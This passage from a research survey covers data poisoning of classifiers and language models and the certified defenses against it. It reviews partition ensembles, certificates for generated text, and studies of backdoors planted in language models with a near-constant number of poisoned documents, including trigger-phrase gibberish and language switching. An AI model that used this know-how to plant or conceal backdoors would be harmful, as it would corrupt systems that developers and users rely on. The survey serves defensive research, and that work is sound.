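The same problem makes the conjecture false for some tasks with noisy labels. Suppose people label an ambiguous sign "stop" 51 percent of the time and "speed limit" the rest, and the learner has to find the more common label. It needs about 4,000 examples to be right 90 percent of the time, so with a million examples, N/n is about 250. But "stop" would lead by around 20,000 labels, so an attacker would have to add about 20,000 wrong ones to defeat a simple majority vote. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the labels approach an even split, so no constant factor can account for it. For photographs with clear labels, the conjecture remains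 plausible but unproved.

Where the conjecture holds, no defense can beat partitioning by more than a constant factor, provided the networks learn from as few examples as any learner could. Suppose a learner trained on n examples chooses the right label 56 percent of the time and the most common wrong one 24 percent of the time. With N/n parts, the gap in the vote is about 32 percent of N/n, so the certificate is half that, or about 16 percent of N/n. For n = 200 and N = 50,000, this gives the 40 changes from the earlier example. A defender doesn't know whether their networks learn from so few examples, and the constant matters a great deal in practice.

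*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture concerns one chosen input, so it may overestimate how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy.

### Learning more from fewer examples

If a network can reach the same accuracy with half as many images, the defender can split the training set into twice as many parts and tolerate about twice as much poison. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the data augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that a network learns more from each one. On CIFAR-10, better augmentation let networks match their earlier accuracy with half the data, and the ensemble's certificates roughly doubled at similar accuracy. On German traffic signs, the networks needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the certificates more than tripled.

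They also tested a defense that seemed to beat partitioning. It labels an image by a vote of similar training images, measuring similarity with a fixed set of hand-designed features. A partition ensemble using the same features reached a similar level of robustness, so the other defense's advantage apparently came from the features, which made learning easier.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested partitioning on a larger dataset, a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. A single network trained on all the data was 52.5 percent accurate. Accuracy fell to 35.9 percent with three parts and 18.3 percent with 16, even though partitioning into 16 parts can certify at most eight changes.

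Voting added only 3 to 8 percentage points to the accuracy of a network trained on one part. A defender can therefore train one network on a small sample and use its accuracy to estimate how many parts the dataset can support. That number depends on how hard the task is. When Wang and Feizi counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top 100, accuracy was 83.2 percent with 16 parts and 97.0 percent with the single network.

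These tests support the idea that data efficiency determines how much poison partitioning can tolerate, but they don't test whether every other defense faces the same limit.

Some datasets are too sparse to divide into enough parts for a useful guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) partitions data for networks that classify items using the links between them. When an attacker can poison both labels and links, the data can be split into only about 10 parts, and the defense has hardly any usable certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

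Pretraining is a more powerful way to reduce the number of examples each part needs. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a pretrained language model to choose the right software tool for a request, using only 100 of the 50,000 fine-tuning examples for each copy. For the median request, a successful attack would have to change at least 249 examples, close to the maximum for 500 parts. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

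### Measuring how many changes each model survives

Partition certificates assume that one changed example gives the attacker complete control of a network's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, drop this assumption for attacks that change only labels. They calculate how many wrong labels it would take to switch each network's vote to each other class, then find the combination of switched votes that changes the ensemble's answer with the fewest wrong labels.

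Suppose 10 models vote seven to three for "cat" over "dog", and "dog" loses ties. An attacker has to turn three "cat" votes into "dog" votes, so the standard certificate is two. If turning the three easiest models takes 50, 60 and 70 wrong labels, the attack takes 180, and the certificate is 179.

For an ordinary network, nobody knows how to calculate these numbers efficiently. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead analyze an idealized network with infinitely wide layers. With strong enough regularization, its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels. With two classes, the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer until it changes. This gives an exact certificate in polynomial time. For ensembles with more than two classes, they use upper and lower bounds instead, which were nearly equal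 in the experiments.

With strong regularization, splitting the CIFAR-10 training data into 10 parts tolerated a median of 219 wrong labels across correctly classified images, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the figure fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. With weak regularization, using more parts sometimes increased tolerance.

A single model could be more robust than an ensemble. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, a single model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80 percent at a level of poisoning where the best ensemble's was zero. Dividing the data limits how many models an example can affect, but it also makes each model easier to change because it has fewer clean examples to outweigh the poison. The standard certificate accounts for only the first effect.

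These certificates do not cover an attacker who adds or alters images. They are also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks they are approximate, though the approximation improves with width. It is therefore too early to conclude that defenders of ordinary networks should use fewer parts.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences all the later ones. An ensemble can vote on every token, but an attacker who changes the third token may change the rest of the answer. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify an answer up to a given token by taking the smallest certificate of any token up to that point.

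They divided a dataset of human preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful, into 20 parts. With 20 parts, the certificates can guarantee an unchanged answer against at most about nine changes to the data. With ordinary voting, they covered about the first six tokens against one change, but less than one token on average against nine. The first token was safe against nine changes for 10 to 46 percent of prompts, depending on the model. A second round of voting between the two leading tokens raised this to between 42 and 62 percent.

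A defender may only need to rule out a particular harmful answer, which allows larger certificates. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote for one token, five vote for a second, and three are split among others. An attacker can make the second token win by switching four of the 12 votes to it, but has to switch seven to make a token with no votes win. For specific harmful answers, the certified length was 20 to 25 tokens with one change and eight or nine tokens with nine changes.

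### Resistance beyond the certificate

Ensembles often withstand much more poison than their certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10 percent of the preference data with a backdoor that made models mention a chosen subject, such as a company or politician. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 35.7 percent for a single model to 1.5 percent for the ensemble of 20. The rate fell in all 24 comparisons, and the highest remaining rate was 5.7 percent.

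The poison was spread over all 20 parts, so the certificates cannot explain this result. Each of the ensemble's models also trained for only 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000. The ensemble's models may have resisted the poison partly because they learned less from the preference data in general. Running the attack on one model trained for 250 steps on the whole dataset would help show how much of the resistance came from shorter training.

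Wang and Feizi offer another reason for this kind of resistance. Randomly dividing a dataset leaves each part with about the same share of poison but fewer poisoned examples. A network whose training set contains only a few poisoned images may memorize them without learning to respond to the trigger in new images. Wang and Feizi call this "poisoning overfitting."

The table shows attack success rates on the small ImageNet images for one network and for an ensemble with 16 parts, whose certificates cover at most eight changes. The attacks used two triggers, a black square of 16 by 16 pixels and a single black pixel.

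| Poisoned images | Square, one network | Square, 16 parts | Pixel, one network | Pixel, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

With 1,281 poisoned images, each part contained about 80, too few for a network to learn the single-pixel trigger. About 24 per part were enough for a network to learn the large square trigger, and the ensemble gave almost no protection against it.

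This extra resistance therefore depends on the attack, and an adaptive attacker could choose a trigger that networks learn from a few examples. Dividing the data leaves the share of poisoned data unchanged, so the resistance should also disappear when an attack's success depends only on that share, as it did in Draganov and colleagues' attack on language models.

### What an adaptive attacker can still do

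An adaptive attack can't break a certificate, because the proof assumes that the attacker knows the whole defense and completely controls every network whose training data they alter. The proof doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so the disguises that defeated SPECTRE don't help the attacker here.

The attacker may try to place each poisoned image in a different part, which is easy if the hash is a simple sum of pixel values. The certificate already allows for this, but Wang and Feizi still use a hash with random weights to make the placement harder to control. If 150 poisoned images landed at random among 250 parts, they would reach only about 113 parts, too few to overturn a unanimous vote. The random weights don't guarantee this extra protection, since the attacker might learn them.

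An attacker can still exceed the certified number of changes or choose inputs on which the networks disagree. When the CIFAR-10 training set is split into 250 parts, more than half of the test images are misclassified or certified against fewer than 10 changes. Classes with few training examples are likely to be more vulnerable, because some parts may contain no examples from those classes.

Partition-based defenses add computation mainly after training. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for smaller parts of the data and trained an ensemble of 16 in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. The ensemble then took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single network took 14. Running Ghitu and Wicker's 500 language models one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses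 about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67 to 54 percent and the median certificate fell from 249 to 163.

Pretraining makes large ensembles practical, but the certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained network, so a backdoor in that network could change every vote at once. To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a defender would have to pretrain separate models on disjoint parts of the pretraining data, which would give up much of the data efficiency that made 500 parts possible. Otherwise, the defender has to trust whoever supplied the pretrained model and its training data.

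## What makes real datasets easier or harder to poison than the worst case?

A worst-case lower bound can hold because of a single fragile distribution, and a defender's dataset may be nothing like it. In experiments, the same fraction of poisoned data barely affects models trained on some datasets but ruins models trained on others.

### Bounding the damage for one dataset

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the most damage any attack could do by poisoning a particular dataset. The method covers defenders who discard outliers and then train a linear classifier on the rest. It assumes the attacker can only add examples but knows the clean data and the defense.

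The calculation uses the classifier's loss rather than its error rate. The loss on an example is zero if the classifier gets it right by a large enough margin, and it grows steadily as the example moves toward the boundary and past it. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never below the error rate.

1. The filter determines which points the attacker can use, because it discards everything else.
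2. For any classifier, take its average loss on the clean data and add η times its loss on whichever allowed point it handles worst.
3. Find the classifier that makes this total as small as possible. The total is the bound.

Training picks the model with the lowest combined loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the model's combined loss can't exceed that of the classifier in Step 3. Its loss on the clean data alone is lower still.

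Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of 2 on the worst allowed point. If η is 3 percent, the bound is 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09, so no attack can push the error above about 9 percent. If a looser filter let through a point with a loss of 20, the bound would be 0.63, which is nearly useless.

The bound assumes that the loss on clean training examples is close to the loss on new examples, which requires enough data or regularization, and that the filter does not remove clean examples the model needs. Computing the bound also requires a clean copy of the dataset, so a defender can use the bound to compare defenses in advance but not to certify data that may already be poisoned.

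Steinhardt and colleagues found it very hard to poison two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4 percent, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The bounds for the two tasks were 7 and 10 percent. But on film reviews, 3 percent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, while a picture of a digit has only 784 pixels. An attacker therefore has far more ways to build harmful reviews that pass the filter.

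These results favor the defender, because the filter used the true average of each class. A real filter has to estimate the averages from data that includes the poison. With up to 5 percent poison, estimating them made little difference on the image tasks. With 30 percent, the attacker could move the estimated averages, and the error rose to 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on the dogs and fish. The strictness of the filter may matter too. Koh and colleagues later raised the error on the dogs and fish to 8 percent with only 3 percent poison, against filters that discarded just 5 percent of each class.

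The method doesn't extend to deep networks, because an attacker might steer training away from the model with the lowest loss, in which case the bound would no longer hold.

### Separation, spread and room for poison

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues looked for the properties that make a dataset vulnerable. They ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers without filtering the training data. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets.

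They explain the variation with three quantities, all measured along the direction in which the clean classifier separates the classes:

- separation: the distance between the class averages
- spread: the standard deviation within the classes
- range: the distance between the most extreme points that the attacker is allowed to add

In the simplest case, each example is a single number and the classifier is a cutoff. The two classes follow bell curves with equal spread, and the attacker can add training examples with any value between −u and u. Suya and colleagues worked out the most damaging attack exactly. It either moves the cutoff or swaps the labels the classifier gives to high and low numbers.

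Suppose the class averages are −2 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The clean cutoff is 0, with an error of 2.28 percent. According to their formula, 3 percent poison can move the cutoff by only 0.12, which raises the error to 2.36 percent. Reversing the classifier would raise the error to 97.7 percent, but that requires a u of at least 96, which is 24 times the distance between the classes. If the class averages are −1 and 1, a u of 53 is enough to reverse it.

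The error jumps suddenly because this simplified classifier can change its cutoff and direction but not how steeply its score rises. When Suya and colleagues removed that restriction in simulations, the error rose gradually as u increased.

The table shows their results for linear support vector machines with 3 percent poison. Low ratios should mean a vulnerable dataset.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase from poison (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ range |
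|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (predicting income from census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs or fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability. The classifier makes many mistakes on the Adult data, but poison adds few more. Removing borderline emails from Enron nearly eliminates the clean error and leaves the dataset just as easy to poison. (For this table, Suya and colleagues computed the ratios only on examples that the clean classifier got right. This matters mainly for Adult.)

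Comparing seven datasets can show only a correlation, but one experiment changed the range of allowed pixel values while keeping the clean data fixed. Allowing pixels up to three times as bright as normal doubled the damage on 1s and 7s, from 2.2 to 4.4 points. No real image could contain such pixels, so the experiment tests the explanation rather than a realistic attack.

Reducing the range is not always enough. On Enron, a filter raised the ratio of separation to range from 0.01 to 0.11 but lowered the error under attack only from 34.8 to 28.8 percent. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18, so the two classes overlapped as much as before.

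A defender may be able to increase the separation between classes by using better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell ships from trucks, using features from several networks trained on clean images. The poison did less damage when the features separated the classes better, with a correlation of −0.98 between separation and damage.

The evidence for networks trained on poisoned data is weaker. With similar small networks, poison raised the error by 1.1 points on handwritten digits and 4.3 on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 had the lower ratios, as the theory predicts. With a larger network for CIFAR-10 and a stronger attack, the error rose by 9.6 points on the digits and 13.7 on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 had the higher ratios, so the ratios predicted the wrong order. They may be useful for comparing datasets under one architecture, but not across architectures.

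Known attacks on average error also do much less damage to networks than the certificates allow. A vote of 500 networks can't certify any CIFAR-10 prediction against 250 changed images, or 0.5 percent of the training set. The best attack of this kind that Suya and colleagues cite used 3 percent poison on a single network and lowered its accuracy from 95 to 81 percent. They think it possible but unlikely that an undiscovered attack could bring the accuracy to zero with only 0.5 percent.

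None of this protects a dataset from backdoors. Researchers have planted them even in datasets of handwritten digits, where a trigger can use pixels that are blank in clean images.

### Rare examples

Real datasets also have structure that helps the attacker. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that rare and atypical examples make up a large part of many datasets. To get close to the best possible accuracy, a learner then has to memorize the labels of examples it has seen only once or a few times. A model memorizes a label, in Feldman's sense, if it predicts the label correctly when the example was in its training set and probably wouldn't otherwise.

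Suppose there are 1,000 unusual kinds of road sign, each making up one in 50,000 images, and that their meanings can't be inferred from other signs. Together they make up 2 percent of the data. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 37 percent of these kinds appear exactly once, and another 26 percent appear more than once. A learner that ignores anything it has seen only once loses about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. One that requires ten examples loses about 1.3 points, which is all the accuracy it could have gained by learning these signs.

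A defense that ignored every pattern with 150 or fewer examples would stop many of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, but it would also ignore all the unusual signs.

A filter may not be able to tell poisoned examples from useful rare ones. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) points out that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabeled examples, even when nobody has attacked the dataset.

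Feldman and Zhang found support for the theory in image classification, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) reports support in language tasks. It is less certain how much typical datasets depend on memorization. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical results generalize.

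Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, quantify this trade-off in a simple linear model. Each example carries information about one feature, and a few examples are much larger than the rest. The defender caps the influence of every example. A low cap discards the signal in the large examples, while a high cap lets each poisoned example do more harm, so the best cap depends on η.

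Without such extreme examples, the extra error from poison would normally be proportional to η², so 100 times less poison would do 10,000 times less damage. With them, the benefit is much smaller. When the chance that an example's size exceeds t is 1/t² and every feature has plenty of examples, the extra error is proportional to η, so 100 times less poison does 100 times less damage. If each feature instead has only a few examples, the extra error is proportional to √η, and the damage falls only tenfold. A single poisoned example can then outweigh all the clean examples of its feature, so using less poison mostly reduces the number of ruined features rather than the damage to each one.

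### Why learned features need weaker triggers

A network that learns its own features may also be easier to backdoor than one whose features are fixed. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes how strong a trigger has to be for a given η, where the strength, α, is the distance the trigger moves an input.

With fixed features, the model is a linear classifier, and poisoned examples give it a weight proportional to ηα in the trigger's direction. At test time, the trigger moves an input by α in that direction, which changes the model's score in proportion to ηα × α = ηα². To keep this change constant as η shrinks, α must grow in proportion to η^(−1/2).

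With learned features, the model can also use the square of an input's position along the trigger's direction. Training gives this squared feature a weight proportional to ηα². The trigger makes the feature about α², so the score changes in proportion to ηα⁴. To keep that change constant as η shrinks, α only needs to grow in proportion to η^(−1/4).

An attacker with 100 times less poison therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong against fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong against learned ones. With 10,000 times less poison, the factors are 100 and 10. For small η, the attack hardly affects clean accuracy in either case.

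On simulated data with the same averages and covariances as handwritten 3s and 8s, an attack with η = 1 percent and a trigger of strength 1 succeeded 97 percent of the time with the squared feature and 15 percent without it. Seddik and Seddik also trained ordinary neural networks in two ways, one that let them learn features and one that kept the features almost fixed. Attacks on the networks that learned features worked with a weaker trigger at every η tested.

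The formulas assume a single artificial neuron, bell-shaped data, an unlimited number of examples, and a learned feature that aligns with the trigger as closely as possible. When Seddik and Seddik used training to set the feature's direction, the alignment was about 0.6 to 0.95 of the maximum. Their experiments on the scaling rule used an η of 1 percent or more, while attacks on large datasets often use far less.

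The paper presents the result as an explanation for why the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the dataset, but its formula does not imply this. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formula requires a fixed poisoned fraction η, so a dataset 20 times larger would need 20 times as many poisoned examples. If the attacker kept the number of poisoned examples constant, the trigger would have to be 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times for fixed features.

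### A nearly constant number of documents

The experiments they were trying to explain are reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

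The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but in none with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The poisoned fraction η therefore fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack did not get noticeably weaker.

The larger models were also trained on more data, so if larger models are easier to poison, that could have canceled out the effect of the extra clean data. To check this, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data, and the results were similar.

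The fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range of dataset sizes while keeping the model fixed. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger, with a success rate above 80 percent, took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows extremely slowly, roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit about as well.

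The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the learning rate. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. The behaviors tested were simple, such as producing gibberish, changing language or complying with a harmful request. More complicated behavior might take more examples.

The experiments also don't show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and similar training nearly eliminated it in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But those examples trained the models to do the opposite of the planted behavior, and a defender who didn't know about the backdoor might not think to include them.

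Other kinds of damage depend on the share of poison instead, as Draganov and colleagues found for their attack on language models' preferences. Halder and colleagues found that corrupting part of the training data made language models worse at predicting clean text, by an amount that followed a power law in η.

A likely reason for the difference is that clean data can counteract some behaviors but not others. Ordinary documents rarely if ever contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them doesn't show the model what should follow it. In one of the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues included one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example and enlarged the dataset only with harmless requests, so most of the added data had little to do with the backdoor. But a general preference for Catholicism or Ronald Reagan affects answers to prompts without a trigger, and every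 clean answer may weaken it a little. This explanation fits Manoj and Blum's theory, in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data.

### What ordinary training gives up

If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is right, the best possible learner could tolerate poison in proportion to the size of its dataset, so with 22 times as much data it should withstand about 22 times as many poisoned documents. But the models that Souly and colleagues trained did not become more resistant as the data grew. None of the lower bounds described so far makes this weakness unavoidable, so it seems to come from ordinary training, which fits one model to all the data and lets it learn any pattern in the rare examples.

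A defender could in principle recover some of the lost tolerance by partitioning the training data. If the 260 billion tokens were split at random into 20 parts, each part would have 13 billion tokens, about as many as the 600-million-parameter model normally trained on, and an average of 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents. In the experiments, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor in a model of that size. An attacker would need around 2,000 documents to put 100 in each part, and a larger dataset could be split into more parts, which would raise that number further.

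No certificate would cover this resistance, and a different trigger might need fewer examples. The defender would also have 20 small models that vote on each token, instead of the single 13-billion-parameter model that most developers would collect 260 billion tokens to train.
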